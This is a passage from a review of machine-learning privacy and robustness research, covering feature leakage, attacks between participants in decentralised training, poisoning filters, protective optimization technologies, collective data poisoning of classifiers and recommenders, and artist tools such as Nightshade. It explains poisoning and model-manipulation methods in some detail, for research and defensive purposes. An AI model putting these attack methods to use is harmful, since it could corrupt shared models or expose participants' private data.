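The theorem guarantees only that some attribute leaks, not that a sensitive one does. It also measures leakage as a ratio, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as one from 50 to 100. Stadler and colleagues suggest that a narrower definition, covering only attributes that an attacker could efficiently identify, might allow a better trade-off. But it would give up the original promise that the features reveal nothing else.

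Their experiments show that the leak can involve sensitive attributes. They used 13,143 face photographs with 12 yes-or-no labels, and trained networks to predict each label in turn. An attacker trained on a fifth of the photographs guessed the other labels, first from the task's label alone and then with the network's features as well. For every task, the features improved the attacker's guess about at least one other label by more than they improved prediction of the task's own label. A network trained to detect smiles helped the attacker guess whether the person was white, and one trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

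The researchers then applied a censoring method, which trains the network to hide one chosen attribute. The method hid that attribute, but another always leaked by more than the network's gain on the task. They got similar results with other network designs, with hospital records, and with a second censoring method on the Adult data, where two of the four attributes tested leaked too much.

Stadler and colleagues prove that least-privilege learning is subject to the same limit on usefulness as local differential privacy, in which each person adds noise to their data before sending it. Advocates had also hoped that least-privilege learning would sacrifice less usefulness than differential privacy.

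### Training without a central server

The same leak appeared when people trained a model together and shared only the gradients computed from their data. In federated learning, the best-known form of such training, participants keep their data and send model updates to a central server, which averages them and returns the result. The server has access to everyone's update. Decentralised learning removes the server, and participants instead send their updates to a few neighbours and average what they receive, so information spreads gradually through the network.

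Advocates of decentralised training said, mostly without evidence, that removing the server improves privacy. A large survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), had already listed the risk that one participant could reconstruct another's data. Pasquini and colleagues tested the privacy claim with attacks that a participant could carry out.

| Attacker | What he sees in each round |
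|---|---|
| Federated participant | The average of all updates |
| Federated server | Every individual update, unless encryption hides them |
| Decentralised participant | Every neighbour's individual update |

In decentralised training, each participant's update mostly reflects the data of that participant and those nearby until the models converge. In a chain, for example, the first participant's model gives a weight of 1/2 to her neighbour's latest update, while the fifth participant's update reaches her with a weight of only 1/54. Membership inference worked better on these updates than on the federated average, even when the system overall showed almost no overfitting.

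Adding connections spreads information more evenly, but it also lets each participant see more. An attacker connected to all of a victim's neighbours can compute the model she started the round with, then subtract it from the update she sends to get the gradient computed on her private data. Pasquini and colleagues used such gradients to reconstruct photographs from batches of 16, as a server in federated learning could.

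An active attacker can also choose the victim's model. Suppose she averages three values for one weight: her own 4, a neighbour's 5 and the attacker's. If he wants her to end up with 7, he sends 12, because (4 + 5 + 12) / 3 = 7. He does this for every weight, choosing values that make her next update reveal as much as possible. The attack takes two rounds, and the researchers used it to reconstruct images from batches of 64. If a schedule prevents him from sending last, he can use the previous round's values with similar results.

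Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, blocks most of these attacks, but an attacker who controls two participants can get around it. The attacker connects both to the same neighbours but only one to the victim, so the difference between the two sums is the victim's update. Restricting who may connect to whom would help, but enforcing this would probably require a central authority, which decentralised training was supposed to remove. Participants who connect only to people they trust are safer, if their trust is justified.

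### The reply from advocates of decentralisation

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, reject the conclusion. They measure how much an attacker's view reveals about each participant's gradient and rank the designs from most to least leaky:

1. federated learning without secure aggregation;
2. decentralised learning without it;
3. decentralised learning with it;
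4. federated learning with it.

The first two are equal only if every participant is connected to every other, and the same is true of the last two. The first gap arises because an attacker sees only its neighbours' gradients, while a curious server sees everyone's. Among ten participants with four neighbours each, an attacker sees the gradients of four of the nine others. Ji and colleagues also object that Pasquini and colleagues assumed an honest server and relied on one membership attack that other studies had found unreliable. In their own tests, two membership attacks gave inconsistent results.

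The objection to the attack is fair, though it does not affect the reconstructed photographs. The objection about the server is weaker, because Pasquini and colleagues compared a decentralised participant with a dishonest server. They found that a participant with enough connections could do as much as the server, so a system might contain many such attackers instead of one. Both results can be correct, because Ji and colleagues average over attackers who follow the protocol and have a fixed number of neighbours, while the lab's attacker chooses his connections and may send false updates. An organisation that fears only a curious server gains something from removing it, but secure aggregation, which also hides individual updates from such a server, ranks higher in Ji and colleagues' own comparison.

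*Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) defends a different protocol, in which an attacker learns sums across the network and the differences between successive gradients. It finds that this protocol leaks about as much as centralised federated learning for simple models and less for deep networks. The analysis covers only eavesdroppers and participants who follow the rules, so it does not address the attacks that send false updates.

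### Filtering out harmful updates

Participants can also send false updates to damage the shared model, a form of poisoning. The usual defence is a filter that rejects suspicious updates. Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that the two common kinds of filter work well only for participants who have little to gain from training together.

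Some filters accept an update if its distance from a reference, such as the participant's own update, is within a limit. A participant whose reference and limit let through every good update and no harmful one could build a good model alone by searching among the accepted updates. With an imperfect limit, an attacker can stay just inside it and move the model a little in each round. In a test on handwritten digits with 18 honest participants and 2 attackers, a tight limit stopped almost all learning within 50 rounds. A looser limit let the honest participants learn quickly, but the attackers took nearly full control of their models in the same time.

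Other filters test the updated model on the participant's own data. A hospital that has never treated a certain disease can learn the most about it from the others, but it has no patient data on that disease with which to check their updates. With a tenth of the digit data, a participant accepted 32 to 37 percent of the updates that made the model worse, even though nobody was attacking.

Raynal and Troncoso repeated the first kind of attack on two published applications. In one, ten participants, two of them malicious, trained a model to detect diabetes. The final error rate was 32 percent, the same as the best result in the original study, but the model predicted that no patient had diabetes, and 32 percent of the test patients did. In the other, eleven cars, one of them malicious, trained a shared steering model. With two of the three filters, the model always predicted an angle of zero.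 Its error was also more than twice the published figure, but the researchers trained for 300 rounds and the original study for 3,000, so that comparison is less useful.

The proofs rule out a perfect filter, but a partial one may be good enough where mistakes do little harm. Raynal and Troncoso accept a partial filter for advertising but not for medicine or driving.

In all these cases, the promised protection was for the average person or against an outsider. Low average leakage does not protect the 353 people in the smallest census group, and hiding features from eavesdroppers does not hide them from the service that receives them. Removing the server protects participants from the server, but not from the neighbours they exchange model updates with.

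## The case for protective optimization technologies

Private training and careful auditing do not help people when a system harms them by doing exactly what its owner wants. A navigation app that sends its users down a quiet street to save them time harms the people who live there, however well it protects everyone's data. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) propose that the people affected should intervene from outside the system, using tools the paper calls protective optimization technologies. The paper grew out of work with Ero Balsa of KU Leuven. Kulynych, Overdorf, Troncoso and Gürses presented the final version in Barcelona in January 2020, at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

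*POTs: Protective Optimization Technologies* uses "optimization" to mean a company's continual adjustment of its service to raise some measure, such as profit or time spent, using feedback from users and their surroundings. The paper mainly criticizes research on algorithmic fairness, which tries to stop algorithms from treating some groups worse than others and usually relies on the companies that run the algorithms to fix them.

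### The machine and the world

The argument starts from the work of Michael Jackson, a software engineer who separated the machine that programmers build from the part of the world it is supposed to change. The two interact only through what the machine can sense or control. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates this with a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that no more people enter than have paid, but the computer cannot detect anyone entering. It can only register coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock it. The programmer therefore relies on the facts that nobody can push a locked barrier and nobody can enter without pushing. Given those facts, the program only has to keep the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins.

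The facts about the turnstile are the domain assumptions (K), the zoo's wish is the requirement (R), and the rule for locking the barrier is the specification (S). In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) holds that a design is sound only if K and S together imply R. If visitors can climb over the barrier, K is false, and the zoo loses money even though the software works correctly. Jackson (2021) gave a graver example in a talk, the landing of an Airbus A320 in Warsaw. The aircraft's reverse thrust worked only on the ground, which the software inferred from signs such as turning wheels, but the wheels did not turn on the flooded runway.

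### What a fair algorithm leaves out

Most fairness methods apply to a system's specification (S). They require an algorithm's inputs and outputs to have some property, such as equal error rates for two groups. Kulynych and colleagues object that fairness is a requirement on the world, so nobody can establish it without checking the assumptions about the system's environment (K). For example, a police department could use a program that distributes patrols evenly between neighbourhoods, but if encounters with the police are more dangerous for minorities, equal patrols still do them more harm. A rental platform could treat all its guests alike and still push up rents for neighbours who have never used it.

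They also object that fairness research counts only discrimination as harm. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, give the example of Uber, which could offer every group of drivers the same pay and chance of rides while its matching keeps wages low for all of them. Similarly, bad loans and unsafe housing still harm people when they are distributed evenly across groups. A fairness fix can also add harm, for example if a company collects more sensitive data to balance its training set.

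Finally, they object that fairness research relies on the provider to apply the fix. A provider may profit from the harm, or may want to stop it and be unable to. Players of the phone game Pokémon Go found fewer creatures in rural areas and majority-black neighbourhoods, and the game's maker struggled to correct this. The makers of the navigation app Waze have no regular way to hear from people who live on its routes but don't use it. Overdorf and colleagues reject the habit of describing such harms as design accidents, since some may be intentional.

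Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, defend fixing algorithmic systems from within. They argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because investigators can examine the whole decision process, but only if the law imposes suitable requirements.

Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department has since provided a test. Meta agreed to bring the mix of people who see each housing advertisement, by race and sex, close to the mix in the eligible audience. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing, which turns on Meta's correction. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the racial mix was more than 10 percent off the target without the correction and within 10 percent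 with it.

Meeting the legal target did not guarantee fair access, however, because the settlement counts how often an advertisement appears, not how many people see it. If Meta showed an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, it would score as perfectly balanced. Across all 36 pairs, the corrected advertisements reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average and cost 12.02 percent more per person reached. In four of six comparisons for a hair product, the correction reduced the number of people reached in both groups. When Imana and colleagues split the budget themselves, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so the loss was avoidable.

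These results support Kleinberg and colleagues on the value of legal requirements. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as a job or credit offer, where Meta applies its correction voluntarily, the racial mix stayed more than 10 percent off. But the results also support the complaint about inputs and outputs, because Meta met S while fewer people heard about the offers. Overdorf and colleagues want regulation, taxes and democratic control to make companies bear the harm they cause, and they offer tools that people outside the companies can use when that fails.

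### Measuring an externality

Kulynych and colleagues call such harm an externality, which in economics means a cost that a company's activity imposes on others. To measure it, they imagine a well-meaning provider. Let θ stand for the system's settings, U(θ) for the provider's gain, B(θ) for the true benefit to everyone the system affects, and B̂(θ) for the provider's version of B. The provider considers only settings at which it cannot raise U without lowering B̂, or the reverse, and picks the one with the highest B̂. Call that setting θ*, and call θ° the one it would have picked if it had known B. The externality is

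ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°),

which is negative if the provider's mistake does harm. This is a very generous assumption about companies. The setting with the highest B̂ is always among the candidates, so the provider in effect maximises B̂ and uses U only to break ties.

Suppose θ is the number of cars, in hundreds per hour, that a navigation app sends down a side street, and

B = −(θ − 1)².

The best number is 100 cars. If the company misjudges it by e hundred cars, it chooses θ = 1 + e and the loss is e². Sending 110 cars gives a loss of 0.01 and sending 150 gives a loss of 0.25, so an error five times as large causes 25 times the loss.

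The loss is small at first because B is flat at its maximum. Its slope, −2(θ − 1), is zero at θ = 1, so the first few extra cars make almost no difference. The same holds for any smooth B with a single peak. Near the peak, the loss has no term proportional to e and is about half the curvature times e², which is called a second-order loss.

Kulynych and colleagues derive a version of this for systems with many settings. They find that if the provider moves a small share of its attention from B̂ to B, the true benefit rises at a rate at least proportional to the square of B's slope at the provider's choice. In the example, that slope has size 2e, and the rate is 2e². They conclude that harm grows quadratically as the provider's view departs from the truth. This is a warning about large errors, but it also means that a company that gets nearly everything right does hardly any harm.

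The derivation behind this reassurance assumes smooth benefit functions with a single peak, a provider that almost maximises its own version of B, and a small error. If the street jams at 105 cars, 110 cars cause a traffic jam, and the harm is much larger than 0.01.

Leaving people out is rarely a small error either. Suppose drivers' benefit is −½(θ − 2)², which is highest at 200 cars, and residents' benefit is −½θ², which is highest at zero. Their sum is −(θ − 1)² − 1, which is the B above apart from a constant. A company that counts only its users, the drivers, sends 200 cars. Total benefit is then 1 below its maximum, a hundred times the loss at 110 cars.

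### Harm that better knowledge does not prevent

By this definition, a provider that knows B exactly causes no externality. Kulynych and colleagues nevertheless describe several harms that such knowledge would not remove:

- The goal itself may be harmful. A surveillance network that recognises faces of every skin colour equally well still takes away everyone's privacy.
- Every available choice may be bad, as when a program distributes unsafe homes or badly paid jobs.
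- The provider may lack the money to act on what it knows. Even if Waze's makers understood the peculiarities of every street, they probably could not afford to run a service that respected them all.
- The provider may have no reason to care about B, or may gain by making others bear its costs.

They add that no function can fully capture human needs, or the politics and unequal power that surround a system.

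The surveillance example shows a weakness in the formula. ΔB compares a system with the best version of the same system, so the best possible surveillance network has an externality of zero. Including "switch it off" among the allowed settings would solve this. That change would not help the tenants, who need better housing, which no setting of the program can provide.

### Changing what the system sees

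A protective optimization technology, or POT, is a tool that people affected by a system use to change what it senses, by altering their own inputs or their surroundings, without modifying its code. Kulynych and colleagues argue that affected people should have this tool because they see the harm directly, know their own interests better than a company can model them, and do not need the company's goodwill.

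A protective optimization technology (POT) may eliminate a harm or at least mitigate it. It may also shift the harm to a place where it does less damage or is easier to deal with. It may also expose the harm, because a company that tries to block the tool reveals what it wants to protect. This last benefit is the least certain, since companies also block ordinary fraud, and an outsider may not be able to tell why a company blocked the tool.

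The paper defines inputs very broadly. For Uber, they include what riders and drivers do in the app, data from other companies and cities, and the state of the market and the law. A mayor who redesigns a street or a legislature that raises drivers' pay could therefore count as deploying a POT. This fits the idea of acting from outside, but it makes the term less useful for distinguishing a new kind of tool from ordinary politics.

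The design problem has two levels, because the provider reacts. Let x be the inputs the system would receive if nobody intervened, x′ the altered inputs, C(x → x′) the cost of altering them, and B_pot the benefit as the tool's designers see it. The task is to choose x′ so as to

minimise { C(x → x′), −B_pot(θ′) }, where θ′ = argmax over θ of U(x′; θ).

Designers of a protective optimization technology look for changes that do the most good with the fewest resources, knowing that the provider will respond by choosing the settings that then suit it best. The search for an evasion attack doesn't include this second level, because the attacker leaves the model unchanged.

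The residents could add obstacles that slow traffic on the side street. Suppose each unit of delay lowers the app's preferred number of cars by 100 and costs 0.5, and the company still counts only its drivers. With x units of delay, the app sends 2 − x hundred cars. If the designers use the true B and weight cost and benefit equally, they minimise 0.5x + (1 − x)², which gives x = 0.75 and 125 cars. The sum of cost and loss is then about 0.44, compared with 1 if nobody acts.

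### What people have already built

Kulynych and colleagues list 17 existing tools and tactics that fit the idea: six from academic research, eight already in use and three by artists. Many were meant to counter the harm listed for them, but some had another purpose. For example, researchers who found ways to evade copyright detection wanted to strengthen it.

| Tool or tactic | Origin | Harm it counters | Who has to act |
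|---|---|---|---|
| Printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition | Academic | Surveillance, discrimination | One person |
| Essays written by a program to score well with the automated grader of the GRE, a graduate admissions test | Academic | Biased grading | One person |
| Uber drivers log off together, wait for the fare to rise, then log on again | In use | Low pay | A group |
| AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks every advertisement | In use | Profiling, manipulation | A group |
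| Road markings that trap a self-driving car | Artistic | Risks of testing on the public | One person |

Only three of the 17 examples need a group: the Uber and AdNauseam tactics, and a campaign in which customers of the grocery service Instacart tipped 22 cents in the app and paid the rest in cash at the door. Ten rely on rules of thumb rather than calculating the best change. The two-level formula doesn't fit all of the examples. The eyeglasses, for instance, leave the face recogniser's settings, θ, unchanged, so their benefit comes from its output for one wearer.

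The list describes what each tool's users want to achieve, without evidence that they achieve it. In the essay *Stirring the POTs*, Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa concede it is unclear how well such tactics work. Kulynych and colleagues designed two more tools, one to keep through traffic out of towns and one to reduce wrongful loan refusals, and tried them in simulations.

### Gaming the system

Companies and many researchers would call most of these tactics gaming. The drivers' tactic, for instance, raises their pay by making riders pay more. Kulynych and colleagues answer that their concern is social justice, and that in this context such tools serve the people least able to cope with a system's effects. Overdorf and colleagues cite earlier studies finding that protecting systems against gaming can reinforce inequality. In Phenomenal World's *Optimizing the Crisis* (2019), an interview with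 Gürses and Overdorf, Gürses recalls early listeners objecting that the group was "messing with systems". She asks why nobody had questioned the ethics of companies that build their services on roads and other taxpayer-funded infrastructure.

That reply works better for some tactics than for others. A driver who logs off says nothing false and is free to stop work at any time. Some residents have falsely reported road closures to keep Waze users off their streets, and this deceives other drivers as well as the company. Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa say that such acts are feedback rather than dishonesty, because the system's purpose is to control traffic, not to gather knowledge, but a driver who detours around an imaginary closure has still acted on a false statement.

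Computer scientists may also condemn such tactics partly out of habit. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) read 88 researchers' statements about the social impact of their papers on attacks and defences for NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. In 62, the researchers treated a system's resistance to attack as good in itself, whatever the system was for. In 38, they assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good, in eight they rejected this, and in the other 42 they took no clear position. The four readers, including Kulynych, were all critics of these assumptions, though at least two of them judged each statement.

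Not all researchers who want to use attacks for good accept shifting harm. The definition in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) rules out "introducing new kinds of societal harm", which might include overcharging riders.

### Who decides what counts as harm

The residents know their own interests, but B measures the benefit to everyone. If they replace the true B in the street example with their own benefit, −½θ², they add 1.5 units of delay and cut the traffic to 50 cars. They spend 0.75 on delay, and the true benefit is 0.25 below its peak, so the combined loss to everyone is 1, the same as if nobody had acted.

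Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa admit that whatever benefit function a POT uses, some people will disagree with it or suffer from the tool, and that a POT can reproduce every harm of the systems it opposes. They reply that optimization systems already impose a benefit function on people who never agreed to it. This is a fair point against the companies, but it gives the residents no guidance on how to treat drivers or the next street along. The researchers also describe strategies that deliberately hurt other people, such as sabotaging a service for an influential minority of its users, who are more likely to bring about a change.

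Unequal power is another problem. Kulynych and colleagues warn that if several groups deploy competing tools, those with the most knowledge and money will probably build the strongest ones. Search engine optimization and spam are both forms of counter-optimization, and neither mainly serves people with little power. Kulynych and colleagues want designers to build tools specifically for people with few resources, but nothing in the two-level formula favours them.

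They also doubt the formula itself. They cite the economist Amartya Sen's objections to judging everything by its consequences and to maximising total welfare without regard to who receives it. They write that they "struggled to express POTs in the utilitarian logic", since a tool that lowers the provider's utility is hard to justify if the goal is to maximise that utility. A separate B partly solves this, but if benefits are summed, a large gain for many drivers can still outweigh severe harm to one street. In the interview, Gürses says that more optimization can't really improve optimization systems, and the same objection applies to a POT produced by an optimization program.

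Gürses considers POTs necessary but not sufficient. She calls them a bit conservative because they take the system for granted and mostly give it "unsolicited feedback". She contrasts them with a project that inverted the purpose of predictive policing by forecasting financial crime, in effect proposing a different system.

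## Protective optimization technologies tested on traffic, credit and later collective action

Kulynych and colleagues designed two POTs themselves. One is for towns that a navigation app fills with commuter traffic, and the other is for people with little money whom a bank's scoring model wrongly denies loans. They tested both in simulation, without changing real streets or taking out real loans.

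### Slowing streets so that an app avoids a town

Leonia, New Jersey, is close to a bridge into New York City. As Waze became popular, it directed more drivers through the town whenever the highway was busy. Leonia briefly closed its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues instead looked for streets that the town could slow down, for example with lower speed limits, stop signs or speed bumps. They didn't know how Waze chooses routes, so they assumed that it sends drivers through the town if any route there is quicker than the highway. The task is then to find the lowest-cost changes that make every route through the town take at least as long as the highway, a known problem called shortest-path interdiction.

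Suppose drivers can take a 5-minute highway or cut through a town, entering by Mill Road (2 minutes) and leaving by Elm Street (2 minutes) or Oak Street (2.5 minutes). The town can make any street take 75 percent longer, at a cost equal to the street's normal driving time in minutes. Slowing only Elm Street doesn't keep drivers on the highway, because they can switch to Oak Street and get through in 4.5 minutes. Slowing only Mill Road raises the two routes to 5.5 and 6 minutes, so the highway is faster than both.

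| Highway takes up to | Cheapest streets to slow | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | None | 0 |
| 5.5 minutes | Mill Road | 2 |
| 6 minutes | Mill Road and Elm Street | 4 |
| 7 minutes | All three | 6.5 |
| Longer | No solution | – |

The table ends at 7 minutes because the quickest route originally took 4 minutes, and if no street can become more than 75 percent slower, no route can either.

A real town has too many routes to check one by one, so the program gives each junction a number. The number at the end of a street can exceed the number at its start by at most the street's travel time. With Mill Road slowed, the entry could have 0, the middle junction 3.5 and the exit 5.5. Adding up the differences along any route shows that it takes at least 5.5 minutes, so one condition on the entry and exit numbers covers every route. A standard solver then chooses the cheapest streets to slow,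 using a 0-or-1 variable for each.

Leonia's map has 251 junctions and 661 street segments. Kulynych and colleagues estimated driving times from the length and type of each street, assuming 25 mph on residential streets, and added time for intersections. If the town does nothing, Waze starts routing drivers through it when the highway drive takes more than 4.0 minutes, at a speed of about 31 mph. If the town can make segments 25 percent slower, it keeps these drivers out until highway traffic falls to 26 mph, or to 19 mph if it can make them 75 percent slower. The speeds are approximate. The 26 mph figure is given with a highway time of 5.1 minutes, but a stretch that takes 4.0 minutes at 31 mph would take about 4.8 minutes at 26 mph.

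Lieusaint, in France, is larger, with 645 junctions and 1,248 segments. Waze starts routing drivers through the town when highway traffic slows to 16 mph, and a 75 percent slowdown keeps them out until highway traffic drops below 10 mph. The solver also found a plan for Fremont, California, which has 9,215 junctions.

The slowdowns delay residents too, because they drive on the same streets. Making a 25 mph street take 75 percent longer to drive turns it into a 14 mph street. Kulynych and colleagues measured the delay as the increase in average travel time between any two points in town. The increase was much larger with the 75 percent slowdown than with smaller ones, and larger in Lieusaint than in Leonia.

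No plan works once highway traffic stops, because any moving street is then quicker. Kulynych and colleagues also expect Waze to send the drivers elsewhere, so the tool would shift the harm to other places. If the next town slowed its streets too, residents of both towns would drive more slowly. The model also keeps the highway's travel time fixed, but drivers who stay on the highway add to the jam and could slow traffic there until the town's changes stop working.

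### Repaid loans that change a scoring model

The credit tool uses poisoning. A group of volunteers takes out loans and repays them, and the bank's next model learns from these records. The aim is to help people with little in their bank accounts whom the current model wrongly refuses. A program chooses the loans in four steps:

1. It lists applications that volunteers could make. The researchers built this list from repaid loans of people outside the target group, trying every combination of the details an applicant could change.
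2. It drops applications that the current model would refuse, because nobody can repay a loan they didn't get.
3. For each remaining application, it retrains the model with that one loan added. It measures the new model's error on the target group and adds a term meant to limit the effect on everyone else.
4. It picks the applications with the lowest totals, up to a set number.

The test used a public German dataset of 1,000 loans, of which borrowers repaid 70 percent. A logistic regression trained on 800 of them correctly classified 75.5 percent of the other 200. Adding ten chosen loans, equal to 1.25 percent of the training data, cut wrong refusals in the target group by nine. When the bank also received 10 or 50 random loans from other customers before it retrained, the reduction was seven. Wrong refusals outside the target group did not change on average.

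However, wrong approvals increased, and they rose sharply from the seventh added loan. By then, the added loans had begun to change how much weight the model gave to a loan's purpose. The program scores each loan separately, so it cannot predict their combined effect. The volunteers could stop at six loans or give more weight to the scoring term that protects other results.

The volunteers' task is easier in the simulation than it would be in practice, because they have the bank's training data and can retrain its model as often as they like. Kulynych and colleagues think the volunteers could use a stand-in model instead, because poisoned records that work on one simple model often work on another. The group must also include people from suitable backgrounds who can afford to borrow and repay, which the researchers call idealistic.

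Kulynych and colleagues call their own assumption that credit is a benefit naive. Lenders charge poorer people more, so a tool that brings them into the credit system may be an instance of "predatory inclusion", in which people gain access on terms that make them lose their property in the long run. The researchers are not sure that any technology can counteract such a system.

### How small a group can be

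Ten loans were enough to shift a model trained on 800, but platforms train on far more records. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) calculated what share of the records a group has to control. The group makes up a fraction α of the people in the training data, and its members agree on a marker and a label. For example, freelancers might add an unusual dash to their CVs and list themselves as software developers. The group's success is the probability that the retrained model gives this label to a random person's CV when the marker is added.

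For a classifier that makes the best possible use of its data,

success ≥ 1 − r · d · (1 − α) / α,

where r is the share of ordinary records that contain the marker by chance. The gap d, which is at most 1, measures how far the group's label trails the most common label among such records.

Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 101,000 CVs belong to the group, and one in 1,000 of the other 100,000, or 100 CVs, contains the dash by chance. In the worst case, none of these 100 has the label "software developer". The classifier goes by the majority among CVs of the same kind, so each of them can cancel out at most one member's CV. The group therefore loses at most 100 of its 1,000 votes, so at least 90 percent of marked CVs get the label. The formula gives the same result, 1 − 0.001 · 1 · 100 = 0.9. About 1 percent of the people are enough to achieve this. If only one CV in 100,000 contained the dash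 by chance, about 0.01 percent would be enough.

Hardt and colleagues tested collective action on nearly 30,000 freelancers' CVs, using a small language model that assigns up to ten computing skills to each. They inserted a rare dash after every 20 words. Members of the collective who could change both the text and the label controlled the model's answer by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training CVs. Members who could change only the text had to alter about 10 percent of the CVs that already had the desired label, or between 1 and 5 percent of the whole dataset. Even then, the model did not consistently rank that skill first. In August 2024, they corrected their account of how the results depend on a classifier's imperfections, which does not affect the calculation above.

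The marker is unrelated to skill, so clients looking for a developer get worse matches, and freelancers who don't know about the dash lose work to those who do. A platform that noticed could delete unusual characters before training, and the group would have to start again with another marker.

People also need a reason to join. Suppose joining costs c, and someone who stays out still gets a share s of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if the group's success rate is above c / (1 − s). With c = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the group must already be succeeding 40 percent of the time, which takes about 167 members in the example. If s is 0.9 instead, joining is never worthwhile, however large the group. Hardt and colleagues suggest that somebody could invest in the group until it is large enough to sustain itself.

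### Playlists and rival groups

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* describes a milder tactic for musicians. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) had a simulated group of fans add one new song to their existing playlists. A streaming service's model learns from playlists which songs tend to follow one another, so the new song's position matters. In one version, the fans put it directly before a song that is popular in the group's playlists, so they all teach the model the same connection. In the other, they put it after the rarest song in each playlist, where the model has so little competing data that one placement may be enough. Putting the song in the same position in every playlist was largely ineffective.

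The test used a public version of a recommendation model that Deezer, a large streaming service, has used. It was trained on a public collection of a million Spotify playlists. Groups that controlled less than 0.01 percent of the training data got a song recommended up to 40 times as often as an average song that was equally common in the data. As few as 60 playlists could have a noticeable effect. Most other recommendations stayed the same, so listeners were little affected, and no particular artist was harmed much.

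A recommendation list has a fixed length, though, so each place the new song gains is lost by another song. Fans of famous musicians can use the tactic too. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Yu et al., 2024) describes how millions of fans in several countries push topics into the trending lists and repeatedly play muted videos to raise their idols' rankings. The fans believe this works. If it does, it favours performers who already have huge, organised followings, and a new band's 60 playlists would have little effect by comparison.

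Groups can also get in each other's way by accident. In experiments with text classification and recommendations, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group with nearly 100 percent success on its own could fall to nearly 25 percent when another group acted on the same system. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the formula to cover this case. With an ideal classifier, the guaranteed success falls by

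(overlap between the markers) × (size of groups that want a different label) / (own size).

If a second group of 1,000 freelancers wants the label "web developer" and half of its altered CVs look like those of the first group, the first group's guarantee falls from about 90 to 40 percent. The guarantee would not fall if both groups wanted the same label.

A group has to know a lot to use these formulas, and researchers have tried to reduce how much. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how members can calculate a guaranteed minimum success from their own pooled records. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) provides limits that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the other groups.

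### Pictures that resist imitation

Artists have also taken up tools against image generators. Glaze and Nightshade make small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. Together they had more than 8.8 million downloads by June 2025, according to *Light in the darkness*, a Technical University of Darmstadt press release (Paradowski, 2025).

Glaze, a free program released in March 2023, is meant to stop a model from learning an artist's style. Its developers warned from the start, in *Glaze* (2023), that imitators could still use older, unprotected works and that no such tool can be certain to withstand future methods.

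Nightshade is a poisoning tool that alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them learns to draw the wrong thing for a particular word. It is meant to deter companies that ignore artists' requests not to train on their work. *Nightshade* (2023) argues that filtering out the altered pictures would not defeat this purpose, because a company that does so has done what the artists asked.

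This argument fails if a company can remove the alteration and keep the picture. *LightShed*, which researchers from Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio presented in 2025, does this. It recognised 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no unaltered ones. It also works on Glaze. Because Nightshade and Glaze are public, anyone can make many protected pictures and train a program to recognise what was added. The University of Cambridge says that the researchers published the method to tell artists about the weakness.

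*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) had already examined Glaze at its highest setting and two similar tools, and concluded from a study with human judges that imitators could easily get around all three.

The artist is at a disadvantage because she has to act first. Once she posts a picture, an imitator can save a copy and wait for a better way to remove the protection. A new version of Glaze protects only the pictures she posts afterwards. The resident of Leonia is in a better position because the town can change its streets again if Waze changes its rules.

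*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) found that protection varies 1.6 to 1.9 times as much from one artwork to another as it does between repeated runs of the imitating program. An average score therefore hides the pictures that a tool fails to protect. Before posting, an artist can use the study's program to identify pictures that no available setting is likely to protect and decide whether to share them. The study leaves open which methods, if any, withstand the strongest removal techniques.

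### What providers and courts can do

A provider that trains a model with differential privacy may weaken a group's influence without intending to. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment with differentially private training and added tests on images and bank marketing records. They varied epsilon from 1 to 15 and found that the group had to be larger to succeed when epsilon was smaller.

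The privacy guarantee hardly restricts a group. At epsilon = 1, it allows one person to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, but for 125 people acting together the factor is e¹²⁵, which is effectively no limit. The training method is what hinders them, because clipping reduces the unusually strong influence of the marked records and the added noise obscures what remains. Solanki and colleagues point out that a company using this as a defence against a sizeable group would also make its model less accurate. They found no evidence that any company has used privacy to block collective action, though they cite cases in which large technology firms have used it to justify excluding others.

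The law can be a more serious obstacle for workers. US platforms mostly classify gig workers as independent contractors, and antitrust law restricts agreements between independent businesses. *Designing Individualized Policy and Technology Interventions to Improve Gig Work Conditions* (2023) warns that courts can therefore treat any joint action by these workers as cartel conduct, and proposes an exemption. The Uber drivers who log off together are an obvious example, because the purpose of their agreement is to raise the fare.

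Other tactics involve deception. After ride-hailing companies in India and Nigeria abruptly cut their bonuses, drivers began faking their locations and using extra phones to order rides for one another, so that they could reach the number of trips required for a bonus. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) presents this as resistance to unfair changes. But the rides were not real customers' trips, so a company would have a stronger case against these drivers than against those who only log off.

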